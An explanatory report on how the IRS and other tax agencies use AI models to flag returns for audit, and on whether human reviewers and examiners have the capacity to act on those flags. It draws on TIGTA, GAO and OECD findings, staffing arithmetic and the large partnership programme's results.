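# Can human reviewers keep pace with the cases that AI flags in tax and customs enforcement?

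## How does a machine's flag become a tax case, and where do people check it?

Tax and customs agencies receive far more than they can check by hand, so they have to choose which returns, taxpayers and shipments their staff will examine. This choice is called case selection. *Compliance management* (2025), part of the yearly statistics that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers from tax agencies, reports that on average close to 30 per cent of tax administration staff work on audit, verification and investigation. Agencies use statistical models and fixed rules to decide which files those staff should look at. A model gives each return a risk score, a number used to rank cases by expected non-compliance or expected revenue. A flag is a return, taxpayer or shipment that a model or rule marks for a closer look. Staff then decide which flags to pursue.

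The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, estimates that $688 billion of the tax people and firms owed for tax year 2021 was not paid voluntarily and on time. Underreporting, which is what audits mostly look for, accounts for $542 billion of that. Both figures appear in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a review by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

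Once an agency has built a model, it can score another million returns at little extra cost, but each audit takes a trained person's time. The agency's review capacity is the number of trained staff hours available for triage and audits in a given period. Flags can pile up because the model marks more returns, the agency employs fewer reviewers, or so many flags are poor that reviewers spend their hours on returns with nothing wrong. These causes need different remedies, even though the backlog looks the same from outside.

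### One return, from filing to collection

When an individual US return for tax year 2021 reaches the IRS in April 2022, the IRS scores it with the Discriminant Index Function (DIF), a formula that dates from 1969. High-scoring returns go, highest first, to triage, a short check in which staff decide whether a flag becomes a case. In this step, which the IRS calls classification, they decide which issues on the return deserve an audit, if any, and what type of employee should do the work. Audits can also start in other ways. About 29 per cent of the field audits that the IRS's Small Business/Self-Employed Division closed in fiscal year 2023 started from a DIF score, though TIGTA notes that the share can vary widely from year to year.

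That definition of triage refers to a human, which is now out of date for these returns. Classifiers used to sort them by hand, but IRS managers told TIGTA that different employees reached different results on the same pool of returns, and that the task took examiners away from audits. The division replaced manual classification with a machine-learning model, which it runs about six times for each tax year as more returns arrive. The model attaches its top three issues to each selected return. The change let the IRS move 14 classifiers to audit work, and its managers estimate that the extra audits could produce about $26.1 million a year in additional assessments, or nearly $1.9 million for each person moved. Nobody has measured the actual increase in assessments.

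The earliest audits of tax year 2021 returns could open in October 2022, about six months after filing. An examiner receives the return with the three suggested issues attached, and the examiner and a manager may drop any of them or add others. Because returns are no longer classified manually, this is the first point where a person evaluates the model's output.

The next step is the audit, a full review of the taxpayer's return and records. The IRS calls this an examination, though it also uses that word for narrower checks by mail. The examiner writes up any adjustments issue by issue. The length of an audit depends on the taxpayer. The corporate audits that the IRS's Large Business and International Division closed in fiscal year 2023 took more than a year on average, and audits of large partnerships can take several years.

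Agencies judge how well they select cases by what the audits find. The hit rate is the share of audits or inspections that find a violation, and the no-change rate is the share of closed audits that leave the return as filed. Yield is the extra tax and penalties found, per audit or per staff hour. A set of audits can have a high hit rate but a low yield if most of the errors are small.

If the examiner finds more tax due, the taxpayer can agree or take the dispute to the IRS's Independent Office of Appeals. If they still disagree, the IRS sends a formal notice, and the taxpayer normally has 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. The IRS must assess the extra tax, meaning record it as owed, before the assessment deadline, legally called the assessment statute of limitations. US law generally allows three years from filing, or longer if the taxpayer left out a large part of their income, and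 sets no limit for fraud. For the return above, the deadline falls in April 2025. An examiner has two and a half years to finish if they open the case in October 2022, but six months if they open it in October 2024. After assessment, collection staff generally have ten years to collect the money.

### When the agency counts its staff first

Another part of the IRS, the Wage and Investment Division, runs these steps in a different order. It audits people who claim refundable credits, chiefly the Earned Income Tax Credit for low-income workers. The division decides how many audits to do before it picks any returns, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Staff use a planning model to propose how many audits of each type to start each month, within the limits of available staff hours and the number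 of suspect returns on hand. Managers settle the final plan.

The division fills the places only after this planning step. Most of its audits come from a system called the Dependent Database, which applies rules to each return and compares it with outside records, including child support orders and a Social Security file that links parents to newborn children. A scoring model then rates the returns that the rules catch, and the system selects from the ranked list. Because the planning step keeps the number of open cases within what staff can handle, surplus flagged returns stay on the list below the cut-off, where they are much less visible than a pile of unfinished audits.

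The division conducts all of these audits by post, and it opens most of them before it pays the refund so that it can freeze the credit until the audit ends. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, the IRS closed 25 to 36 per cent of the Dependent Database audits because the taxpayer did not respond. When this happens in an audit opened before the refund is paid, the IRS withholds the money, so a taxpayer can lose a refund without ever speaking to an examiner.

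It also distorts the measure of success. The IRS counts these closures as audits that changed the return, so they lower the no-change rate even though nobody has established that the claim was wrong. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the rate without them, and the agency agreed. A low no-change rate in this programme is weaker evidence of good flags than the same rate would be for field audits.

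### Models that learn from audits and models that look for the unusual

DIF is a supervised model, which means it learns from examples with known answers. Its examples are returns that the IRS has already audited, each paired with the result of the audit. They come from the National Research Program, in which the IRS audits a statistically valid sample of taxpayers to measure compliance. The model learns which patterns on a return went together with errors, and it gives a high score to new returns that resemble the ones auditors had to correct.

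The IRS's newer models are unsupervised, which means they learn without audit results. They use the current year's returns to learn how the lines on a return usually relate to each other. For each line, the model computes an expected amount from the rest of the return and subtracts it from what the taxpayer reported. For example, if a firm's sales, payroll and other entries imply travel costs of about $300,000 and the firm reports $1.1 million, the difference of about $800,000 gives that line a high risk score.

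Each method has a weakness that the other lacks. A supervised model needs a steady supply of audits, which are slow and expensive, and it can lag behind new tax laws and new ways of avoiding tax. An unsupervised model keeps up with the latest returns, but it measures how unusual a return is, and an unusual return may be correct. A firm that lost a warehouse to a flood will have strange accounts and may owe no more tax. The model can also miss an overstated deduction if most firms in a trade overstate it, because the overstated figure becomes the expected one.

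Audit results are the obvious way to tell unusual returns from incorrect ones, and TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS did not always use them to update its models. This is partly a problem of timing. The last run of the individual model for tax year 2021 was in February 2023, so it could only have used results from audits opened and closed in about the previous four months. TIGTA said the IRS could still use closed audits to correct later versions, for instance by dropping a type of issue where audits repeatedly find nothing wrong.

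### The Line Anomaly Recommender

The clearest example of people and a model sharing the work is the Line Anomaly Recommender, which the Large Business and International Division began using in March 2021. It covers corporations with total assets between $10 million and $250 million. The division uses it, in place of an older supervised model, to find returns for newly hired examiners to work on. Nearly half of the audits closed under the older model's workstream between fiscal years 2015 and 2018 ended with no change.

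The Recommender, which is unsupervised, estimates a value for every line of the corporate return, compares the estimate with the reported amount, and scores each line and the whole return. The IRS typically runs it at least twice for each tax year, because some corporations file on a calendar year and others on a fiscal year.

Human classifiers then assess the output without seeing the scores. TIGTA gives no reason for this, but it should reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Some influence probably remains, since classifiers can guess that the model found something in the returns they receive. They also have to find the problem themselves, because the IRS does not treat an anomalous line as an audit issue. The division sometimes uses secondary filters alongside or instead of manual classification, so a person may not look at every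 return at this stage.

When this process rates a return as high risk, the division makes it available to field offices, which take it only when they have staff to work on it. Classifiers judge whether the flag is sound, and field managers, who have a fixed number of examiners, decide whether anyone acts on it. Even a sound flag may therefore not lead to an audit.

In this human-in-the-loop design, a person must act on a model's output before it affects anyone. It is unknown whether the arrangement chooses better cases. The IRS tested the Recommender against past audit results before putting it into use but ran no randomised trial, and four years later the division had no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out.

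Few returns reach audit under a related IRS model for large partnerships. For tax year 2021, the IRS counted 1,617 potential large partnerships and sent 150 of their returns to classification. Classifiers sent 79 of those, about half, on to audit, and three returns from outside the 150 were also audited. None of the 82 audits had produced results when TIGTA did its review. The IRS was also reading a sample of returns that the model had rated as free of risk, which can show what the model misses.

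### What a flag costs in human time

A flag does not always lead to an audit, and the alternatives require very different amounts of staff work. Automatic correction requires the least. When a return contains an item the law plainly does not allow, such as a claim above a statutory limit, the IRS places a hold on the amount so that it cannot be refunded or set against tax. People write the rule beforehand and handle taxpayers' objections.

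A soft letter points out a possible error without opening an audit. Staff have to draft it, choose who receives it and read the replies, but the same letter can go to thousands of people. Brazil's tax authority has used AI to tailor the tone and message of these letters to the taxpayer's profile, according to the OECD's *Tax administration*.

A customs inspection usually takes an officer far less time than a tax audit, because it involves checking documents, scanning a container or opening it. But the goods may have to wait at the border for the inspection, so a shortage of inspectors becomes noticeable within days.

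Audits take the most staff time, though the amount varies greatly. IRS officials told GAO that the agency can do more audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit because they are limited in scope and less time-consuming. A year-long corporate audit does not take a year of working time, because much of the year is spent waiting for documents, but it still requires a trained examiner's attention repeatedly over that period. The number of flags is therefore a poor guide to workload unless one also knows what the agency does with them.

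### How common these systems are

The IRS listed 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Forty-three of the 126 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of the 43, the model produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to pursue an audit or investigation.

The twelvefold rise overstates the growth. The IRS had started 43 AI projects before August 2022 that it did not list in its inventory until 2023 or later, so part of the increase comes from better record-keeping. (The number of compliance uses is also 43, by coincidence.) Still, the agency began 84 of the 126 projects between June 2022 and June 2025.

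Tax administrations in other countries have also adopted AI. In the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, 9 per cent of administrations reported using AI in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2023, when another 24 per cent were introducing it. The most common use is detecting fraud and evasion, according to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026). In France, for example, the tax authority compares aerial photographs with property declarations and sends suspected mismatches to staff for review.

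These surveys count an agency with one chatbot the same as one that scores every return. An agency can also have a model without anyone reviewing the cases it flags. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never deploy a model for ranking returns for audit, because the programme might have no one left to do the audits after the 2025 staff cuts.

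## When do flags outrun reviewers?

A tax agency can keep up with its models only if the work they create fits into the hours its staff have. Suppose that a model produces F flags in a year and that each flag takes h₁ hours of triage. The agency also carries out A audits, which take h₂ hours each. If its staff have C hours for all of this work, then

F·h₁ + A·h₂ ≤ C

Triage and audits draw on the same staff hours, so each additional flag that needs triage leaves less time for audits. The agency can complete at most (C − F·h₁) ÷ h₂ audits, where C is the total staff hours available, F is the number of flags to triage, h₁ is the hours needed to triage one flag, and h₂ is the hours needed to complete one audit.

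### A worked example

A hypothetical agency has 60 reviewers who each have 1,500 hours a year for triage and audits, or 90,000 hours in total. Its model flags 20,000 returns. Triage takes one hour per flag, which leaves 70,000 hours for audits. At 40 hours per audit, that is enough for 1,750 audits. If half of them find a violation, the agency identifies 875 returns with violations.

Now the agency lowers the risk score at which the model flags a return, and the number of flags doubles to 40,000. Triage takes 40,000 hours, which leaves 50,000 hours, enough for 1,250 audits. To find 875 violations again, the agency needs a hit rate of 70 per cent.

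A lower threshold is unlikely to produce that improvement. If the risk score ranks returns well, those just below the old threshold are less likely to contain violations than those above it. Suppose that 30 per cent of the original 20,000 flags contain a violation, but only 10 per cent of the new ones do. The agency now has 8,000 returns with violations to choose from instead of 6,000, but they make up 20 per cent of the flags instead of 30, and it can still audit at most 1,750 returns. The extra flags help only if the model ranks returns badly and triage staff can spot strong cases among the low scores. The hit rate could then rise, but an hour's review of each return is unlikely to raise it from 50 to 70 per cent.

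The agency could instead cut triage to 20 minutes per flag. Triaging 40,000 flags would then take 13,333 hours and leave time for 1,916 audits. The agency would need a hit rate of only 46 per cent in those audits to find 875 violations.

| Flags | Triage per flag | Hours left for audits | Audits | Hit rate needed for 875 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 hour | 70,000 | 1,750 | 50% |
| 40,000 | 1 hour | 50,000 | 1,250 | 70% |
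| 20,000 | 20 minutes | 83,333 | 2,083 | 42% |
| 40,000 | 20 minutes | 76,667 | 1,916 | 46% |

Shortening each review from an hour to 20 minutes helps only if staff still choose which returns to audit almost as well as before. Saving 40 minutes on each of 60 flags frees 40 hours, the time one audit takes. If the quicker check sends more than one extra compliant return to audit for every 60 flags, the agency would do better to keep the full hour.

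### Losing staff and losing accuracy

About 33 per cent of the IRS's revenue agents, who carry out audits, left in the recent staff cuts, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*. If the invented agency lost a third of its reviewers, it would have 60,000 staff hours left. With 20,000 flags at an hour each, triage would still take 20,000 hours, so audits would fall from 1,750 to 1,000, a drop of 43 per cent. With 40,000 flags, they would fall from 1,250 to 500, a drop of 60 per cent. Audits fall by a larger percentage than staff unless the agency also triages fewer flags.

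Poor flags reduce the number of violations found without changing the backlog. If the hit rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent, the agency still completes 1,750 audits but finds about 438 violations instead of 875. The inequality stays the same, so an agency that tracks only its workload would miss the problem.

US Treasury leaders expect AI to help offset the IRS's staff cuts, according to TIGTA (2025). AI can do this only if it shortens triage, shortens audits or raises the hit rate. A model that only produces more flags adds to the remaining staff's workload.

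### Ranked lists, thresholds and holds

Whether extra flags overload reviewers depends on what the agency has to do with them. With a ranked list, staff start at the highest risk score and stop when their hours run out, so the list cannot overload them whether it holds 40,000 flags or 4 million. The IRS's audits of refundable credits work roughly like this, because managers set the number of audits before the system picks the returns. Byrnes (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing, Enforcement, and Detection*, recommends giving reasons and the relevant discrepancies with each ranked lead, since an auditor cannot act on a bare score of 94. Good reasons could also shorten triage.

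Returns below the cut-off get no attention, even if some contain violations. Leaving them unaudited may still be the right decision. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026), a theoretical model of how an agency should audit firms, sorts firms into classes and calculates for each class how much the tax gap would shrink if the agency audited more of it. It compares this gain with κ, the value of a little more audit budget. In the model, the agency should fully enforce the classes whose gain is above κ and exempt those below it from profit audits. A smaller budget generally means a higher κ and more exempt classes. An unreviewed flag is therefore not in itself evidence of failure, although the rule assumes that the agency can estimate these gains reasonably well.

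Ranking is harder when flags arrive over time. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a paper on software that detects computer intrusions, replayed alerts in the order they arose. With a cap of ten alerts, earlier alerts filled the queue and the system discarded both genuine candidates, even though four of its five models had agreed on them. A higher cap recovered them. In a test on other data, a cap of ten kept both attacks and a cap of five missed both. The first result therefore shows what can go wrong, but it isn't a typical failure rate.

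A tax agency that receives returns over many months can make the same mistake if it commits all its audit hours after a model's first run. It can hold some hours back, but then it has to guess how worthwhile the later returns will be to audit.

With a threshold list, by contrast, staff must triage every return above a set score, perhaps because an internal rule requires a recorded decision on each one. The number of flags then determines the workload, which can exceed what staff can do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on institutions that review large numbers of submissions, calculates the next period's backlog as the current backlog plus the review time that new work needs, minus capacity, with a minimum of zero. If a triage team has 1,600 hours a month and new flags need 1,800, the backlog grows by 200 hours a month and reaches 2,400 hours after a year. The agency can clear this backlog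 with an extra month and a half of the team's work, but a new one will start to build immediately. *Flow-by-Flow* concludes that the backlog stays bounded only if the institution regulates what enters the queue. The obvious way for a tax agency to do this is to move the threshold.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, sets its threshold so that the alerts would fully occupy five analysts, then assigns six to the work. Its review times are assumptions, so it illustrates how to match alerts to staff but does not show how much spare capacity a tax agency needs.

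Review teams need some spare capacity because peak loads can exceed the average. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated review work on several fraud datasets. On one of them, people had to review 46 per cent of events on average, but a team able to review 50 per cent would have been overloaded in 40.8 per cent of the periods observed. Tax returns also arrive in bunches, around filing deadlines.

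### When a flag holds a refund or a container

Some flags hold up goods or payments. A customs flag may keep a container at the border until an officer inspects it, and a fraud flag may freeze a refund. The agency cannot simply leave these flags at the bottom of a list, because someone is waiting for the goods or the money.

The IRS's identity theft filters have produced a large queue of undecided cases. They stopped about 2.6 million returns between 1 January and 18 April 2026, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress* (2026) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers. By 18 April the IRS had released about 1.2 million of the refunds and confirmed 59,000 thefts, which left about 1.4 million returns undecided. The confirmed thefts are about 2 per cent of the flags, but the filters' hit rate can't be worked out while so many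 returns are undecided. Those returns probably contain a higher share of fraud than the decided ones, because honest taxpayers have a reason to come forward and prove who they are, and thieves mostly do not. Even so, the Advocate says the filters have had high false detection rates over the years.

In this design, taxpayers do part of the review work by proving their identity online, in person or by telephone. But the telephone route also needs staff, and employees answered 19 per cent of the 2.4 million calls made to the line for these cases during the filing season. The IRS reduced the workload somewhat by checking its own records, which allowed it to release 269,000 returns without any action by the taxpayer, up from 24,000 a year earlier.

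The wider queue of returns in suspended processing also grew, to about 4.8 million in mid-April 2026, roughly 40 per cent more than a year before. The total includes returns with arithmetic errors or missing information, and a new scanning process for paper returns moved some errors to a later stage, so fraud models alone do not explain the increase. Most suspensions caused no long delay, but about 1.1 million taxpayers received their refunds late, after an average wait of about 5.5 weeks.

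Even the number of flags can be uncertain. For suspected refund fraud other than identity theft, the Advocate's report gives 896,000 suspended returns in one table and 218,000 in another. The tables cover nearly the same period but use different IRS sources. If the higher figure were correct, an agency that staffed for the lower one would have about a quarter of the reviewers it needed.

### Why waiting times rise so steeply

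A queue can form even when staff have enough hours on average, because work arrives irregularly and some cases take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review of AI output:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average time the team needs per task

Here ρ is the share of the team's capacity that the incoming work uses, and c² measures how much the tasks vary in length. The first factor is 1 when staff are busy half the time, 4 at 80 per cent, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. A team that moves from 80 to 95 per cent takes on about a fifth more work, but the average wait becomes nearly five times as long. At 100 per cent, waits grow without limit.

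The second factor explains why a tool that saves time on average can still lengthen the queue. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand and 51 minutes on average with AI. Most AI-assisted tasks need only a half-hour check, but a few contain errors that the reviewer misses and that take a long time to correct later. When one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for the manual team and 42 minutes for the team with AI. Waits are shorter with AI only when the manual team is busy more than about 76 per cent of the time, because the lower average workload then matters more than the variability. The same can happen in tax triage if a quick check clears most flags but occasionally sends a hopeless case into a 40-hour audit.

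Short waits therefore require staff who are sometimes idle. The National Taxpayer Advocate reports that when the IRS aimed for its highest level of telephone service, employees spent as much as 34 per cent of their time waiting for calls. In the 2023 filing season, they waited for nearly 1.3 million hours, enough time to close more than 1.5 million items of paperwork. An agency that holds refunds or containers has to accept some idle time, but one that works through a ranked list does not, because there is always another return to open and no taxpayer is waiting for it.

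Overload may also lead reviewers to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer checks an item only if its chance of containing an error is above θ/(κK), where θ is the cost that extra checking imposes on the rest of the queue, κ measures how effectively checking finds errors, and K is the cost of a missed error. As the queue gets busier, θ rises, so the reviewer lets more items through unchecked and spends less time on the others. This is a theoretical prediction, not an observation of real reviewers. If it holds for tax triage, an overloaded agency might have no visible backlog because its staff have cut h₁.

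### When the deadline turns a backlog into lost cases

While a return waits for an ordinary audit, the agency loses time because the three-year assessment deadline is running. The taxpayer usually does not know about the wait and loses nothing by it. The IRS's Large Business and International Division usually does not start an audit with less than 12 months left before the deadline, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), so it would normally have to open one within two years of filing. If classifiers take six months to finish with a return, it can wait another 18 months for an examiner.

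The invented agency, with its full staff, spends an hour on triage per flag. If triage sends one flag in ten to audit, 20,000 flags a year produce 2,000 new cases. The agency completes 1,750 audits, so the backlog grows by 250 cases a year. With 40,000 flags, it gets 4,000 new cases and completes 1,250 audits, so the backlog grows by 2,750 cases a year, eleven times as fast as with 20,000.

Suppose also that staff take the oldest cases first and that each case can wait at most 18 months. With 40,000 flags, the backlog reaches 6,000 cases after a little over two years. It then stops growing, because 2,750 cases a year pass the cut-off before anyone opens them. A manager might see the steady backlog and conclude that staff have caught up, while more than two-thirds of new cases are never reviewed.

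Working through the oldest cases first also wastes the risk ranking, because the agency then drops cases by age instead of risk. It would do better to close the weakest cases as soon as they arrive and save its time for the strongest. Slow triage adds to the losses by using up the time available to review cases, as when the IRS left 345 questionable partnership returns unexamined in 2024 for lack of staff and time.

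### Does capacity always set the number of audits?

The examples so far might suggest that agencies always detect more than they can pursue, and that only staff hours limit the number of audits. Byrnes makes the related argument that tax authorities hold more information than human auditors can analyse unaided, and that AI turns this data into enforcement capacity.

Recent IRS results loosely fit the view that staff hours matter. Audit revenue fell 35 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*, and the agency lost many auditors that year. But audit revenue had risen 41 per cent the year before. Audits can take years to produce money, so staffing in a single year is unlikely to explain swings this large.

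The claim fails outright when an agency has too few good cases. An agency audits as many cases as its staff have time for or as many as are worth auditing, whichever is fewer. If the invented agency's model produced only 5,000 flags and triage sent one in ten to audit, triage would take 5,000 hours and the 500 audits would take 20,000. Reviewers would have 65,000 hours left over, so hiring more of them would not help. The agency could lower its threshold to fill the time, but many of the extra audits would probably find little.

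An accurate flag may also be hard to act on. In an Indian state, machine learning accurately identified ghost firms, fake suppliers that sell fraudulent deductions, but the tax authority's collections did not rise significantly. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* attributes this partly to friction in the auditors' workflow and a shortage of resources. The models had also learned from proxies that did not match the violations officials could legally act on, a problem that more auditors would not have solved.

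In Senegal, officials were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out a full audit if an algorithm had selected it than if an inspector had. A general shortage of hours would not explain this gap, since it would affect both kinds of audit. The officials may have had good reason, because the audits that inspectors selected also uncovered more evasion.

Finally, review capacity depends partly on how managers assign staff. The IRS unit that helps victims of identity theft had the equivalent of 1,321 full-time employees in February 2026, but they spent 15 per cent of their hours answering telephones during the filing season. More than 500,000 victims were waiting an average of about 20 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. The National Taxpayer Advocate could not say whether the delays came from too few resources or from inefficient processes.

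## What happened when the IRS flagged more returns than it could audit?

The IRS faced a problem like the invented agency's when it tried to audit more large partnerships. A partnership passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns, and pays no income tax itself. Some of those partners are also partnerships, so an examiner may have to follow a transaction through several layers to find who owes tax on it.

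Partnerships with at least $10 million in assets filed 140,577 returns for tax year 2011 and 334,686 for tax year 2023, according to TIGTA's March 2026 report on large partnerships. The IRS audited 2.7 per cent of the 2011 returns but less than 0.1 per cent of those for 2023. It had good reason to want more audits, because in a 2024 study in which it took part, audits of complex partnerships brought in $20 for every dollar spent, and the average adjustment was eight times as large as in audits of large corporations.

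In 2021 the IRS set up the Large Partnership Compliance programme, which uses a machine-learning model to help choose which of the largest partnerships to audit. When the agency expanded its partnership work in 2023, it said that AI would help it detect cheating and spare taxpayers needless audits that end with no change to their returns.

### One run of the model

For tax year 2021, the IRS narrowed 1,617 large partnerships to 150 returns for classification and 82 audits. The 1,617 came from 282,884 returns that the model analysed, all from partnerships with more than $10 million in assets. Like the Line Anomaly Recommender, the model looked for unusual figures. Tax specialists had told its developers which kinds of transaction carried the most risk. The 150 returns were spread across industries. The IRS first chose 78 returns for audit, then added four because of related transactions. The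 82 partnerships had average assets of more than $10 billion.

Not all of the 1,617 returns were flagged, because the IRS first identified the large partnerships and then assessed how risky each one was. TIGTA's public reports redact much of the detail about the model and do not give the number of returns it rated as high risk, so the share of flagged returns that went unaudited is unknown. But IRS staff known as classifiers assessed only about 9 per cent of the largest partnerships, so few of these returns got any human attention.

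The IRS ran the model only once for that tax year. It wanted classifiers and specialists to finish their reviews within 90 days to leave examiners enough time before the assessment deadline. It also told TIGTA that it had limited resources, including classifiers and examiners, for more runs.

Triaging these returns takes far more work than the hour per flag in the worked example. The Large Business and International Division had found that some examiners consulted specialists late in an audit or not at all, so it moved the specialists' work to before an examiner receives the case. This may save time during the audit, but it also means specialists spend time on returns before anyone knows whether the audit will find anything.

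The programme ran the selection only once, so it left out 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023, or 0.8 per cent of the total. A partnership whose year ends in June can file as late as 15 March with an extension, so it could miss the cut-off. TIGTA objected that this gives some large partnerships a way to avoid a layer of review, and the IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year.

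That gap was small, though, since only about a dozen of the late returns would have belonged to the largest group if they resembled the rest. The 1,467 large partnerships whose returns the programme's classifiers did not assess are a much bigger gap. Running the model more often will not close that second gap unless the IRS also finds more classifiers.

### What the 82 audits have found so far

By 31 December 2025, about two years after the IRS chose the returns, 43 of the audits were still in progress and three returns had no examiner. Most tax year 2021 returns passed the three-year assessment deadline during 2025, so the IRS may no longer be able to assess more tax on those three unless the partnerships agreed to extend the deadline. The other 36 cases had closed, 33 of them (92 per cent) with no change, compared with a no-change rate of 47 per cent for all partnership audits for the same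 tax year.

TIGTA redacted the details of the remaining three closed cases. Its table has separate rows for returns closed with an adjustment and returns closed without an examination, and both show "*1*", TIGTA's code for information that it may not release. The two rows must add up to three, so the audits had probably produced an adjustment to one or two returns.

The final no-change rate will probably be lower than 92 per cent, because audits that find nothing tend to close sooner, as IRS managers pointed out in TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results* (2025). If all 46 unfinished cases ended with an adjustment, the rate for the 82 returns would fall to 40 per cent. If 47 per cent of the unfinished cases ended with no change, as for partnerships in general, it would be about 67 per cent. The programme's overall rate would fall to 47 per cent only if no more than five or six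 of the 46 ended with no change, which seems unlikely given the results so far.

TIGTA concluded that the IRS may need to refine its selection models, but a no-change audit does not prove that the return was correct. The IRS warns that its estimates of unpaid tax may be too low for partnerships, because audits have difficulty detecting sophisticated non-compliance. A partnership with $10 billion in assets can also afford better tax advice than most. If the examiners missed errors, a better model would not help much. The IRS could find out whether they did by having specialists re-examine some of the 33 closed returns.

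A programme with a high no-change rate can also have a high yield. Adjustments to complex partnership returns are so large that one or two might pay for all 82 audits. TIGTA gives no amounts, so we cannot yet conclude that the programme has lost money.

### 483 letters and no audits

In October 2023 the IRS also sent soft letters to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets at the end of one tax year did not match those at the start of the next. A partnership has to attach an explanation for such a difference, and these partnerships had not done so. The IRS selected their returns because of the discrepancy, not through an AI model.

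The letter, called Letter 6585, gave each partnership 30 days to explain the difference, correct the balance sheet or ask for another 15 days. The IRS received no reply from 163 partnerships. It accepted 138 of the 320 replies and rejected 182, for reasons such as insufficient evidence. That left 345 partnerships (71 per cent) without an acceptable explanation.

The IRS could audit a partnership that did not reply or replied inadequately. In April 2024, however, it decided not to audit any of the partnerships on the list. It said it needed the staff for higher-priority work, such as the Large Partnership Compliance programme, and that too little time remained before the assessment deadline.

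Checking the replies had taken part of the time. Managers had planned for two revenue agents to review each reply independently and at the same time, but they didn't have enough staff, so the second agent began only after the first had finished. TIGTA called the reviews unnecessarily duplicative and said that doing them in sequence had significantly lengthened the process. A second reviewer can catch mistakes, but these agents were only deciding whether a return deserved an audit, and an examiner would have gone over the same balance sheet again in any audit.

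Most of the delay came before the IRS sent the letters. Partnerships whose tax year matched the calendar year had to file their 2021 returns by 15 March 2022, or by 15 September with an extension. The IRS sent the letters 19 months after the March deadline and 13 months after the September one. The replies and reviews then took about six months, so a faster review would have removed only part of the delay.

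The division's usual rule against opening an audit in the last 12 months before the deadline affected early and late filers differently:

| | Return filed in March 2022 | Return filed in September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Time left to open an audit when the letters went out | 5 months | 11 months |
| Last month to open an audit under the 12-month rule | March 2024 | September 2024 |
| Assessment deadline | March 2025 | September 2025 |

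When the IRS gave up in April 2024, it had just run out of time to open audits of the partnerships that filed in March. It still had about five months to open audits of those that filed in September, so the shortage of staff must have been a major reason for the decision.

Dropping the cases may have been reasonable at the time. Auditing all 345 partnerships would have added more than four times as many cases as the 82 the IRS had already selected. A balance sheet can also fail to match because of a bookkeeping error that doesn't change anyone's tax. The choice looks worse in hindsight because the audits that took priority have found so little, though no one knows whether auditing the 345 would have found more.

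TIGTA also thought the outcome was unfair to partnerships that had spent time and money on a reply. The 163 that ignored the letter faced no audit as a result. If other partnerships learn of this, they will have less reason to answer the next letter. The IRS had intended to write up the lessons of the campaign, but its managers said in December 2025 that this was not a priority.

### Staff and audits before and after the 2025 cuts

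The IRS abandoned the letter cases while it was still hiring. The table's figures come from an August 2026 TIGTA report, as given in Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). The staff counts include employees who collect unpaid tax as well as auditors.

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and collection staff at year end | 20,098 | 27,217 | 19,612 |
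| Partnership audits started | 6,709 | 2,285 | 1,589 |
| Audits started of individuals with income above $400,000 | about 35,000 | about 58,000 | about 43,000 |
| Extra tax proposed after audits | $31.9 billion | $29.0 billion | $26.8 billion |
| Revenue from audits | $7.1 billion | $10.0 billion | $6.5 billion |

In fiscal year 2024, staff numbers rose by 35 per cent, but the IRS started 66 per cent fewer partnership audits. TIGTA attributes the fall in partnership audits over the two years to a reorganisation, shifting staff, training delays and, eventually, the 2025 workforce cuts. The IRS also started many more audits of high-income individuals in 2024, which may have drawn examiners away from partnerships. New employees add little review capacity until they learn the work, and partnership audits are among the hardest to learn.

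Between January 2025 and January 2026, 31,273 employees, about 30 per cent of the total, left the IRS or accepted an offer to leave, according to TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026). After new hiring, the net reduction was 28 per cent. Accounting Today reports that the departures included 3,864 revenue agents, about a third of all those at the agency. These figures imply that the number of revenue agents fell from about 11,700 to 7,800. Forty per cent of employees aged 55 or older left, so the agency probably lost more than a third of its audit experience.

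Little of the rehiring that TIGTA describes will help with audits. Between September 2025 and early January 2026, the IRS hired 2,287 people for the unit that serves taxpayers, and all but 49 of them were telephone staff. In February 2026 it ordered 1,173 employees from other units, more than half of them in senior grades, to help there for 120 days, and it later extended most of these assignments. Any examiners among them had to stop auditing while they worked there.

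GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) concludes that these staff reductions were neither targeted nor strategic. The IRS rejected no one who applied to the first resignation programme and only nine filing-season employees who applied to the second.

One official measure shows an increase in staff. The IRS reports using 95,226 full-time equivalent positions in fiscal year 2025, more than in the year before. This figure covers the whole year and probably includes many people who had agreed to resign and were on paid leave until September. The number of employees in pay status was 99,628 at the end of September 2024, and Accounting Today reports a later count of 80,967. A year-end count of people in audit jobs would be a more useful measure of review capacity than either figure, but the closest available count combines audit and collection staff. That total had fallen further, to 17,517, by 10 January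 2026.

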